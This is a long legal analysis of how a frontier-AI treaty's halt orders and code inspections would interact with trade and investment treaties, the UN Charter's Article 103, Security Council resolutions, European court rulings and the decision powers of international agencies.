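The 1994 Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investments in energy. Its Article 16 applies where two or more of its parties have made, or later make, another agreement on investment protection or the settlement of investment disputes. Neither treaty may then be read to "derogate from" the other's provisions, but the Energy Charter Treaty's provisions are protected in this way only where they are "more favourable to the Investor or Investment". In effect, an investor can rely on whichever treaty's terms are better.

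The clause covers later treaties as well as earlier ones, so it is broader than the biodiversity convention's. Investors have relied on it against EU governments that cut subsidies for renewable energy. Arbitrators have tended to side with the investors, but the EU's Court of Justice has not.

An AI developer might qualify as an energy investor if it owns the gas plant or solar farm that supplies its data centre. If A and C were both parties to the Energy Charter Treaty, and a halt left a C company's plant in A without a customer, the company would argue that Article 16 preserved its protection whatever the AI agreement provided. A could not easily avoid the claim by leaving the treaty, because existing investments keep their protection for 20 years after a state's withdrawal takes effect.

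### Saying two opposite things

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms. The main exporters of modified crops, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, wanted a clause preserving their rights under WTO law. The EU and many developing countries feared that such a clause would make the protocol useless. The negotiators put both positions in the preamble. One recital states that the protocol does not imply "a change in the rights and obligations" of its parties under existing agreements. The next states that this recital is "not intended to subordinate" the protocol to other agreements.

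A lawyer can quote either sentence, but neither specifies what a state should do when the treaties conflict. An earlier recital says that trade and environmental agreements should be "mutually supportive". This encourages a tribunal to read them together, though it would probably try to do so anyway.

The EU relied on the protocol in a WTO case that the United States, Canada and Argentina brought over its delays in approving modified crops. The panel's 2006 report did not address the contradiction. None of the three complainants had ratified the protocol, and the panel held that it did not have to take into account a treaty that did not bind all WTO members. This was a strict reading of the Vienna Convention's rule on interpretation, and many have criticized it. If a later panel followed it, a priority clause in an AI agreement, however well worded, would not help in a WTO case until every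 WTO member had joined the agreement.

Contradictory wording in a preamble can still help governments reach agreement. It allowed governments that disagreed about trade law to adopt rules on modified organisms, and negotiators on frontier AI could need the same compromise. But if A received a halt order, it could not use such a preamble to determine which of its obligations took priority.

### Separate rules for some of the parties

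A disconnection clause lets some parties to a treaty, usually EU members, apply their own rules to each other instead of the treaty's. The Council of Europe's 1989 convention on cross-border television contains an early example. Its EU parties apply EU rules "in their mutual relations" and apply the convention only where no EU rule covers the subject. Other parties have sometimes complained that they cannot tell which obligations an EU member still owes them.

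The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has a more careful priority clause. Under Article 27(2), EU members apply EU rules to each other on matters within the convention's scope, but "without prejudice" to its object and purpose or to its full application with other parties. The EU's AI Act would therefore govern a matter between France and Germany, but Japan, if it ratified, could still hold either country to the convention.

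Article 27(1) allows any parties that have "already concluded" a treaty on the same matters to go on applying it, so long as they do so consistently with the convention's object and purpose. A frontier-AI agreement would come later, so Article 27(1) would not cover it and the default rules would apply. The agreement and the convention would probably be compatible, because parties to the convention must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, and may exclude activities that protect national security.

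The convention may not yet bind anyone. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, records that ratification but gives no date on which the convention took effect for the EU, which suggests that it was not in force when the entry was made. Armenia signed in January 2026 and Albania in June. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, says the convention takes effect at least three months after five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

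A disconnection clause would have less effect in an agreement on training runs than it does for television. A broadcaster's right to have its programmes retransmitted concerns two countries, which can easily agree on different rules between themselves. A would owe its duty to stop a dangerous training run to every party, because the danger extends beyond A's borders. If A and C were both in the EU and replaced that duty with a looser EU rule between themselves, A would still owe the original duty to parties outside the EU, such as Canada or Kenya. The clause could change procedure, for example by letting EU inspectors do the agency's work in EU data centres.

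### Competing clauses and non-parties

If the AI agreement and the trade treaty each have a clause giving them priority over "any other treaty", both clauses are valid, and each requires A to follow the treaty it appears in. Neither clause has authority over the other, so a judge cannot use their wording to choose between them and must apply the default rules. Under those rules, the later treaty probably prevails between A and C, and the trade treaty governs between A and B. The default rules also apply if both treaties give way, because each refers the judge to the other.

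The Energy Charter Treaty shows that this is a practical risk. If its parties signed an AI agreement with a general priority clause, C's investor would rely on Article 16 and A on the newer clause. A could argue that C had agreed to change the earlier treaty by joining the later one. The investor could reply that Article 16 was written for that situation. An investment tribunal and a tribunal of the agency might well disagree.

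Stronger wording does not make a priority clause more effective. "Notwithstanding any other treaty, past or future" has no more effect than "shall prevail" if the other treaty has its own priority clause. States that later change their minds can also always make a new treaty together. The best-known exception is the UN Charter, whose claim to precedence rests on nearly universal membership as well as on its wording.

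Non-parties are a harder problem because no wording can bind them. The International Law Commission's study group began its advice on priority clauses by saying that they may not affect the rights of third parties. It also advised drafters to make the clauses clear and specific, direct them at particular provisions and, where appropriate, link them to a way of settling disputes. The treaties above mostly fall short of that advice. NAFTA's Article 104, which the trade treaty's own parties wrote, comes closest.

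### The AI drafts

None of the four draft agreements on frontier AI contains a priority clause. They leave conflicts with other treaties to the default rules, although at least three of them would create such conflicts from the start.

The two MIRI drafts have fifteen articles each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the version led by the United States and China, sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. The earlier draft, from If Anyone Builds It, has the same rule.

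In a footnote on how treaties of unlimited duration end, Scher and colleagues mention that the 1994 agreement establishing the WTO superseded the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947. They also consider one mismatch between their draft agreement and an existing treaty. The draft would grant whistleblowers asylum, but the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement before reporting an AI violation counted as a ground for protection. They don't consider whether trade or investment treaties would need similar changes. They expect governments to divide the draft's contents among several agreements, which would also need priority clauses to settle conflicts with one another.

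Both drafts go much further on private contracts in one narrow case, making any term that limits a whistleblower's protected disclosure, such as a non-disclosure agreement, "void and unenforceable". Neither has an equivalent provision for a contract that obliges a developer to keep paying for chips.

Article XII of MIRI's proposed agreement works partly like a priority clause, though it is not labelled as one. It allows "Protective Actions" against dangerous AI projects as a last resort, including cyberattacks and military strikes. Parties agree not to treat a proportionate action as aggression and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. They therefore give up responses against each other that general international law or another treaty might allow. The article also authorises action against non-parties, but they would keep all their rights to object because they have not agreed to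 give any up.

A priority clause could be added later by amendment, and the two versions have very different rules for amendments. The earlier draft requires every party to accept an amendment, unless the agency's council has recommended it, in which case it is enough that no party rejects it within 90 days. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees, so at first the United States and China could by themselves add a clause that put the agreement above every other treaty of every party. A government asked to join on those terms would be wise to demand a limit.

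The 2023 compute-cap treaty comes closest to including a clause on other rules, but the rules it addresses are regulations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) preserves the right of "any State or group of States" to regulate AI by criteria other than computing power, such as a model's capabilities. States may also regulate systems below the treaty's ceiling, but additional rules for the larger of these systems must not "interfere with the obligations" in the treaty. The EU could keep its AI Act under this article, but could not use the Act to permit a training run above the ceiling, which the treaty bans separately.

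The article does not resolve conflicts with other treaties. The draft prohibits the "transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the ceiling, so a party might have to stop a foreign company from selling access to a model that a trade treaty allows it to sell. The parties would settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose, and the draft provides no court to decide disputes if those fail. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, so most of its first parties' trading partners would probably not be bound by it.

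The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is a list of recommended provisions and has no articles yet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) makes the states that join ultimately responsible for pausing a model's development, but does not discuss what happens if another treaty conflicts with that duty. It reports a warning by the legal researchers Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that a series of separate AI treaties could fragment the law. It also finds that trade is one of the two most promising incentives for joining, and describes a proposal in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Few other proposals in the drafts would depend as much on what existing trade treaties allow.

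These gaps are understandable, because the MIRI drafts are illustrations and diplomats often leave such clauses until late in a negotiation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both MIRI and Miotti draw on, has provisions that could help fill them. One article preserves its parties' obligations under two older weapons treaties. The convention also requires parties to review their national rules on trade in chemicals and bring them into line with it.

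### Three clauses for the halt order

The following clauses are invented, though each borrows from an existing treaty. Each must cover both the 90-day halt and the code inspection. C is a party to both treaties, but B is a party only to the trade treaty.

A clause with full priority might read:

> As between the parties, this agreement prevails over any other treaty to the extent that the two are inconsistent. This applies to rights as well as obligations.

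The clause settles nearly everything between A and C. C cannot use the trade treaty to object to the halt or the inspection, and it can no longer argue that trade and AI safety are different subjects under Article 30. Its second sentence stops A from relying on a right in the trade treaty to withhold security information. The clause has no effect against B because it applies only "as between the parties". It is also so broad that, taken literally, it would put a halt order above a human-rights treaty, and some parliaments would refuse to ratify for that reason alone.

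The second option names its targets:

> Halt orders and inspections under this agreement prevail over the provisions listed in the annex. A party that can comply by several equally effective measures shall choose the one least inconsistent with those provisions.

The annex would list the trade treaty's articles on source code and on the treatment of foreign companies, so C would know what it is giving up. The second sentence, taken from NAFTA, would also affect how A carried out the inspection. If inspectors could do their work by reading the code at the developer's office, A should not make a copy for them. The weakness of a list is that if the drafters forget a treaty, C can argue that they left it out on purpose, and A may be worse off than with no clause at all. The annex would also need regular updates, because new trade agreements appear every year.

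B is still unaffected. The last option at least requires A to talk to it:

> Within a year of joining, each party shall identify any treaty that could prevent it from carrying out a halt order, and shall take all appropriate steps to remove the incompatibility. It shall not conclude any new treaty of that kind.

Article 82 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization, is a good precedent. It requires a state with inconsistent obligations to a non-party to take "immediate steps to procure its release" from them. The EU treaties contain a similar duty for agreements that members made with outside countries before they joined. The EU duty can be demanding. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice held that Portugal had breached EU law by failing to adjust or end old shipping agreements with several African countries and Yugoslavia.

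Before the halt, A and B could have renegotiated their trade treaty to add a single sentence, modelled on USMCA, providing that the treaty does not prevent either state from complying with its own obligations under the AI agreement. B would not have to limit any training of its own. It could no longer bring a claim over a genuine halt, but it could still challenge a disguised trade restriction. The sentence should expressly cover the investment chapter, or the developer's owner will argue that its own claim survived.

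B may refuse, or demand a lot in return. A would then have to end the trade treaty or accept that it might owe compensation. If the treaty protected existing investments for years after its end, leaving would not shield A from a claim over this training run. Negotiations could also take longer than the year allowed. A prudent agreement would probably combine the annex with the duty to renegotiate, and require parties to start with the trade partners whose companies own the largest developers on the parties' territory.

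## The UN Charter's precedence over other agreements

State B never joined the AI agreement, so no priority clause in that agreement can bind B. But B is almost certainly one of the United Nations' 193 member states, and the UN Charter has its own priority clause. If the Charter required A to stop the training run, A could rely on that duty against B.

### Articles 25 and 103

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail if they conflict with its obligations under "any other international agreement". Under Article 25, members agree to "accept and carry out" the decisions of the Security Council, the UN body of 15 states with primary responsibility for peace. A state that ignores a binding decision therefore breaches the Charter.

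Charter obligations prevail regardless of the other treaty's date or subject. *The Scope of the Supremacy Clause of the United Nations Charter* (Liivoja, 2008) lists clauses in the NATO treaty and several WTO agreements that preserve Charter obligations.

Scholars disagree about what happens to a treaty that conflicts with Charter obligations. Some think it is void. The International Law Commission's study group, in its United Nations report, took the milder view that the conflicting rule becomes inapplicable, and only to the extent of the conflict. Kolb (2004), in *Does Article 103 of the Charter of the United Nations Apply Only*, argues that a treaty is void if it irreconcilably contradicts a substantive rule of the Charter, such as the ban on the use of force, whereas one that merely obstructs a Security Council decision is suspended and revives automatically when the Council's measures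 end.

The halt order would fall into the milder category, so A's conflicting trade obligations to B would be suspended for 90 days and then resume. A would also have a good defence against B's claim for compensation. In a 1979 passage that Kolb quotes, the Commission stated that sanctions applied in conformity with the Charter are not wrongful within the UN's legal system, even if they conflict with other treaties.

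Whether a Security Council resolution takes precedence over other treaties under Article 103 can depend on whether it requires action or only recommends or authorises it. The Charter's drafters expected the Council to act mainly through binding decisions, but Cold War vetoes made those rare, and from the Korean War onwards it often recommended or authorised action instead. Some lawyers confine Article 103 to decisions because it gives precedence to "obligations" under the Charter. They add that an exceptional rule should be read narrowly and that a non-binding act should not defeat a binding treaty. Their opponents, including Kolb, reply that the Council could hardly function if a treaty with the target state prevented members from acting on an authorisation, and that states have not objected to authorisations on this ground. If the Council only authorised governments to stop dangerous training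 runs, B could argue that A had a choice and should have kept its trade promises. A resolution deciding that all states "shall" stop them would avoid that argument.

### Customary law and private contracts

Instead of the trade treaty, B might rely on customary law, which gives foreign investors some protection against mistreatment and uncompensated seizure. In 1945 a committee of jurists proposed that the Charter should prevail over "any other international obligations", as Liivoja records, but the final text of Article 103 mentions only agreements. This narrower wording is a strong argument that the article does not give the Charter precedence over customary law.

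The opposing argument relies on the Charter's special status and the later practice of states and UN bodies. On this basis, the United Nations study group cautiously found that Charter obligations "may also prevail" over inconsistent custom. According to Kolb, the sanctions against Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s and 1970s raised the question but did not produce an accepted answer. Still, the study group's view seems more practical, since a state could otherwise escape a Security Council decision by invoking a customary rule with the same content as its treaty.

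Article 103 is harder to apply to contracts. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, it told states to apply them "notwithstanding any contract" made earlier. Liivoja cites 17 later resolutions on the same point, up to 2000. These suggest that the Council thinks its decisions can override private contracts. But a company has no obligations under the Charter, so it cannot have the kind of conflict that Article 103 describes. Such a resolution instead obliges states to change what their own law lets the company do.

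In the example, the developer's contract for computing power is under English law. A Council resolution would oblige Britain, like every other member, to give it effect, and British legislation would then determine whether the developer still owed rent. (Some sanctions resolutions go further and bar companies from claiming for contracts that the sanctions prevented.)

### The Lockerbie order

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya surrender two suspects. Libya refused, citing the 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against aircraft, which requires a state either to extradite a suspect or to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Libya said it had chosen to prosecute, and in March 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice to stop the two countries from coercing it.

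Three days after the hearings closed, the Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply with the demands and imposed sanctions. On 14 April the Court refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5. It reasoned that Article 25 required both sides to carry out Council decisions, and that this duty prima facie covered resolution 748. The duty prevailed over the Montreal Convention under Article 103, so whatever rights Libya had under the convention were not suitable at that stage for protection by an interim order.

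The order is the best authority for the view that a Council decision can override a treaty right, but it is provisional. The Court said it was not deciding the resolution's legal effect definitively, and when it accepted jurisdiction in 1998, it left that question for a final judgment. It never gave one, because the parties ended the case in 2003, after a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands had tried the suspects.

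Libya's case is encouraging for A. Libya had a treaty right that predated the Security Council's resolution, and the Council displaced that right within weeks. B would be in much the same position as Libya if the Council ordered a halt.

### Three cases at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Several governments have argued before it that a UN Security Council resolution required them to act as they did. The court has read the resolutions closely and found that they required less than the governments claimed. It has never held that the Convention outranks the Charter.

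British forces in Iraq held Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, for more than three years without charge. Britain argued that Security Council resolution 1546 of 2004 authorised his internment, and that Article 103 therefore displaced his right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. The House of Lords accepted this in 2007, holding that an authorisation was enough for Article 103 to apply. In *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated the Convention. It presumed that the Security Council does not intend to make states breach fundamental human rights, and said it would expect "clear and explicit language" if the Council did. Because the resolution allowed British forces to intern people but did not oblige them to, there was no conflict for Article 103 to resolve.

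*Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) concerned Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman who lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres inside Switzerland. The Council's sanctions committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda, and Council resolutions expressly required states to bar listed people from entry and transit. Switzerland did so, which confined him to the enclave for years. The court accepted that the resolutions' wording was clear enough to defeat its presumption, but it found that Switzerland had some freedom in how to apply the ban and had not used it. For example, Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of Nada in 2005, but Switzerland did not tell the committee until 2009. The court therefore found a violation of his right to private and family life without having to rank the two treaties.

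The last case, *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016), concerned frozen assets. Resolution 1483 of 2003 required states to freeze the property of senior officials of Saddam Hussein's government and transfer it to a fund for Iraq. Switzerland froze the assets of Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom the UN had listed as head of finance for the regime's secret services, and of a company he controlled. The Swiss courts checked that his name was on the list but refused to examine whether it belonged there, saying that Article 103 bound them. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that nothing in the resolution expressly barred judges from reviewing the measures taken to carry it out. It held that the Swiss courts should at least have made sure that the listing was not arbitrary, and that by refusing they had denied him access to a court.

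Mustafayeva, in *The “Supremacy Clause” of Article 103 of the UN Charter*, concludes that the European legal order implicitly recognises Article 103, but argues that regional organisations may claim autonomy for their own basic rules. The recognition is grudging. A lawyer defending the halt in a European court would need a resolution that mentioned code inspections as well as halts, because a judge could otherwise hold that only the halt was compulsory. The state imposing the halt would also have to let the developer ask a court whether the order was arbitrary, and use any discretion it had to limit the damage.

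### Kadi and the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice was more confrontational in the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN committee listed him in October 2001 as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets by regulation. He was not shown the evidence or given a hearing. In 2005 the EU's lower court dismissed his case. It held that Charter obligations prevailed, so it could test the resolutions behind the regulation only against peremptory norms.

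On appeal in 2008, the Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi. It treated the EU treaties as a self-contained constitutional order in which every EU act must respect fundamental rights, even one that implements a Security Council decision, and held that no international agreement could change that. It found that the regulation had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The court said it was reviewing only the EU measure and was not challenging the resolution's primacy in international law. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

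The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons and listed him again. In July 2013 the court ruled for him a second time. It held that EU judges must check that at least one of the stated reasons is specific enough and supported by evidence, and that none of the allegations against Kadi met that test. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in 2012. By then the Security Council had appointed an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal, largely because of such litigation.

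Under *Kadi*, if A were an EU member and the halt depended on an EU regulation, the developer could have the regulation annulled while A remained bound by the Council's decision. The evidence requirement could be especially hard to meet for AI, because the case for stopping a training run might consist of confidential test results. If the agency refused to share them, a European court might have no evidence on which to uphold the order.

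### The argument for a Council resolution

The Council could in principle give the rules of a frontier-AI agreement the precedence that the agreement cannot give itself. The argument has four steps:

1. Frontier AI can be a threat to the peace.
2. When the Council finds such a threat, it may impose general duties on all states, as it did in resolutions 1373 and 1540.
3. UN members must carry out those duties.
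4. The duties therefore prevail over other international agreements.

Article 39 lets the Council determine whether there is a "threat to the peace", a term the Charter does not define. In its 1995 *Tadić* decision, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded this as largely a political judgment, though one limited by the UN's purposes and principles. The Council has found threats in the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and, in 2014, in the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It could make a finding about AI before any disaster occurred. A finding about AI systems that help to make biological weapons would resemble its earlier ones, while a finding about large training runs in general would rest on more disputed forecasts. This first step looks legally sound in either case, because so little prevents the Council from taking it.

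Duties that the Council imposes on all states are more controversial. The Council traditionally dealt with a particular state or conflict. Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, with no end date. Resolution 1540 of 2004 required every state to pass and enforce laws prohibiting non-state actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Both resolutions look like legislation. During the debate on resolution 1540, Pakistan's ambassador objected that a body of 15 states could not legislate for the rest of the world, but Pakistan and all the other members then voted for the text.

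The objection is serious because states normally choose the treaties that bind them, and the Charter nowhere calls the Council a legislature. But Article 41 lists the measures the Council may take short of force only as examples, and the Council adopted both resolutions unanimously. States have since passed laws and submitted reports under them. That practice makes it hard to argue now that general duties are always unlawful. It supports AI duties less clearly, because training a large model, unlike financing terrorism, is an ordinary commercial activity.

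Resolution 1540 is also a poor precedent for overriding treaties. Under its fifth paragraph, none of its obligations may conflict with or alter the rights and obligations of parties to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Security Council could have given the resolution priority over those treaties but chose not to. An AI resolution with a similar paragraph about trade treaties would not help A.

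The duty to obey the Security Council has a limit, because Article 25 refers to decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Liivoja cites several scholars who think a resolution that exceeds the Council's powers binds nobody. A government that disliked a cap on training could argue that the cap exceeded those powers. But no court has a general power to annul resolutions, and in its Lockerbie order the International Court of Justice treated the resolution before it as prima facie binding, so a state that refused to comply would be taking a considerable risk.

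If the resolution is lawful and mandatory, it prevails over conflicting treaties among UN members. Its effect on treaties with non-members is less clear. In 1964 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the law of treaties for the International Law Commission, reported the more widely held opinion that a non-member could still hold a UN member responsible for breaking a treaty between them. Few governments are outside the UN, but they include Taiwan's, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

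Halt orders raise a further problem. A cap written into the resolution would be a Council decision, but a halt order would come later, from the agency. There is a precedent for the Council backing an agency's decision in resolution 2118 of 2013, which required Syria to comply with a decision of the chemical-weapons organisation on destroying its arsenal. But the Council's members could read that decision before they voted. A resolution requiring states to obey whatever the AI agency ordered in future would hand over much more authority. The Council could instead confirm each halt order, but each would then need its own vote, possibly while the training run was nearing completion.

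### The veto and the Council's meetings on AI

A binding resolution needs nine votes and no vote against from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. An abstention by one of the five does not block it. Any of the five can also veto a later repeal, which makes a resolution difficult to undo unless it has an end date. Governments that might tolerate a temporary cap therefore have reason to resist one with no end date.

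The UN Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023 and did so again in 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. France convened a meeting on 23 September 2026, where company executives and scientists spoke. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the members that they faced "an unprecedented threat". He wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

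Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for verifying what frontier models can do. The article does not report either of them asking for a binding resolution. Amodei's ban would be the easiest proposal to turn into one, because Security Council resolution 1540 already requires states to keep biological weapons from non-state actors.

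Council members were far from agreeing on more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council to share best practices and not to establish "a global regulatory scheme", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, which is well short of endorsing a power to order a halt. France wanted an international framework, and Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Given these positions, the United States would probably veto a general cap.

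AI came up again on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and a multilateral framework for managing risk, with "credible and independent oversight". He also described an "uncontrolled race" over AI as a risk to peace, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. Only the Council can make the finding that Article 39 requires, though a Secretary-General can warn it about a threat.

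No draft Council resolution on frontier AI is publicly known to have followed either meeting. The UN text that advanced was a Russian draft in the General Assembly, where all members have a vote. It passed the Assembly's Second Committee in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to a Russian diplomat cited in Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The draft opposes a few countries and companies monopolising AI, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

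General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The law-review article *Article 103 of the United Nations Charter* explores whether obligations in certain Assembly resolutions might also prevail over treaties, but an appeal for wider access to technology creates no obligation that could prevail over a treaty.

### Why the agreement cannot claim Article 103 for itself

An AI agreement could not gain precedence under Article 103 of the UN Charter by stating that its obligations "shall prevail in accordance with Article 103 of the Charter". Article 103 gives precedence to obligations under the Charter itself. The AI agreement would be one of the "other" international agreements over which those obligations prevail, regardless of how its text described it.

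Close links with the UN would not be enough to give an AI agreement the Charter's precedence over other treaties. The 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States on the UN's headquarters in New York exists to put the Charter into effect. Even so, Kolb lists among the unsettled questions about Article 103 whether the American duty to allow access to the headquarters prevails over an extradition treaty. An agreement creating an AI agency that merely reported to the General Assembly would have a weaker claim to precedence than the headquarters agreement.

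Universal membership would help by binding B to the priority clause, but through ordinary consent. B could still leave the agreement if its terms allowed, or make a later treaty that changed which obligations took priority among that treaty's parties. By contrast, Article 103 also applies to later treaties, and the Charter has no withdrawal clause.

The drafters could seek an amendment to the Charter, which needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Or they could ask the Council to adopt the agreement's rules as its own. The Council did something similar in 2007 for Lebanon, whose government had signed an agreement with the UN for a tribunal to try the killers of former prime minister Rafik Hariri. The speaker of parliament would not convene a vote to ratify the agreement, so the Council put its provisions into force through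 resolution 1757, with ten votes in favour and five abstentions, including Russia and China.

That resolution concerned one small country whose government wanted the tribunal. For frontier AI, the Council would be imposing a treaty's terms on states that had declined to join, and at least one of them might hold a veto. The drafters would do better to rely on consent at first and to write the core duties so that the Council could copy them into a resolution later.

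## Binding decisions by an international agency

An AI agency would have only the powers that states gave it in the agreement. The agreement would not mention any particular training run, and an order to halt one would come later, perhaps years after ratification. Whether the agency's decisions override national law, other treaties and contracts is therefore a separate question from whether the agreement itself does.

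### How a decision gets its rank

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention ranks treaties, and an agency's decision is not a treaty. Its legal force comes from the treaty clause that requires the parties to carry it out. If the agreement requires a state to obey halt orders, ignoring one breaches the agreement, so an order that conflicts with the state's trade treaty has the same rank as the agreement. If the agreement only lets the agency recommend a halt, the state has no duty to stop the training run, and there is no obligation that could prevail over the trade treaty.

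The parties may also disagree about which obligation came later. Suppose the agreement takes effect in 2028, A and C make a new trade treaty in 2030, and the agency orders the halt in 2032. A would argue that the order prevails because it came last. C would reply that Article 30 compares treaties, and the trade treaty is the later one. C probably has the better argument, because A's duty to obey the agency dates from 2028. However, A would still owe the halt to every party that had not signed the trade treaty. The drafters could reduce the problem by giving priority to "this agreement and any decision taken under it" and by forbidding parties to make incompatible treaties later.

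An order must also stay within the agency's powers. If the agreement allows pauses only for dangerous capabilities, and the agency halts a training run because the developer has not paid a fee, state A can argue that the order creates no obligation, provided there is a body to hear the appeal.

### Four kinds of power

The table lists four kinds of power, from weakest to strongest. The examples come from the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

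| Power | Example | Who decides | Delay | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | WHO temporary recommendations in a health emergency | The director-general, after hearing an expert committee | None | Nobody |
| Amendment that each state must ratify | Amendments to the Chicago Convention on aviation | Two-thirds of the assembly, then ratification by at least two-thirds of all members | Usually years | States that ratify |
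| Rule that binds unless a state objects | Amendments to the International Health Regulations | A majority of WHO members voting | 12 months after notice | All parties except those that reject within 10 months |
| Rule that binds unless a state objects | ICAO standards | Two-thirds of ICAO's council, unless most member states then disapprove | Three months, or longer if the council decides | All members except those that report a difference |
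| Majority decision that binds everyone | Montreal Protocol adjustments | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of parties voting, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | Normally six months after notice | All parties |

Recommendations are quick to issue but easy to ignore. On 30 January 2020 the WHO's director-general declared Covid-19 an international emergency and advised against restricting travel. The next day the United States announced a ban on most foreign travellers who had recently been in China.

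Amendments are the slowest way to change a treaty's rules. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, ICAO's members agreed within a year to add an article to the Chicago Convention against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Few governments opposed the article, but more than a hundred had to complete their own ratification procedures before it entered into force in October 1998.

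Under an objection procedure, a new rule binds every government that does not object to it, and a government that objects is in the same position as a non-party for that rule. If C objected to a new testing standard for AI models, A could not rely on the standard against C, just as it cannot rely on the agreement against B, a non-party. States still have a practical reason to comply with ICAO standards, because other countries may turn away aircraft that fall below the minimum. ICAO's rules of the air allow no exceptions over the high seas.

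Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a vote that binds even those who voted against it. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Neither change needed ratification. The parties have always made such changes by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made holding out less attractive.

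This power covers only amounts and dates for chemicals already on the list. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which takes much longer. The parties agreed in September 2007 to phase out HCFCs, a family of listed chemicals, sooner than planned, and the decision took effect the following May. In October 2016 they agreed to add HFCs, which were not on the list. That amendment took effect in 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

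### Changing compute thresholds for thirty days

Fixed limits on computation go out of date. Scher and colleagues expect models trained just under their ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time their agreement takes effect, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. If an agency needed an amendment to the agreement every time it changed the limit, it would be enforcing a limit set before those methods existed.

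Both MIRI drafts therefore let the head of the agency make some changes at once if waiting would create a security risk. The head can change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that must be monitored and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's council approves it.

The drafts set different rules for council approval. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It*, the 15 members first try to reach consensus. If they don't reach it within 24 hours, they vote, and a majority of those present and voting decides. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both agree.

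If the agency's head cut the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP after a worrying test result and the United States objected, the council could still keep the lower ceiling in force under majority confirmation. The lower ceiling would end after 30 days under the veto rule. It might end sooner, because another clause lets each council member veto any decision of the technical body, and the draft doesn't specify whether that veto applies during the 30 days.

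The veto also makes a confirmed limit hard to relax, because once both powers have approved a lower ceiling, either can block an increase. They have similar control over new training runs. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a developer in Kenya could not start one if either country's inspectors refused.

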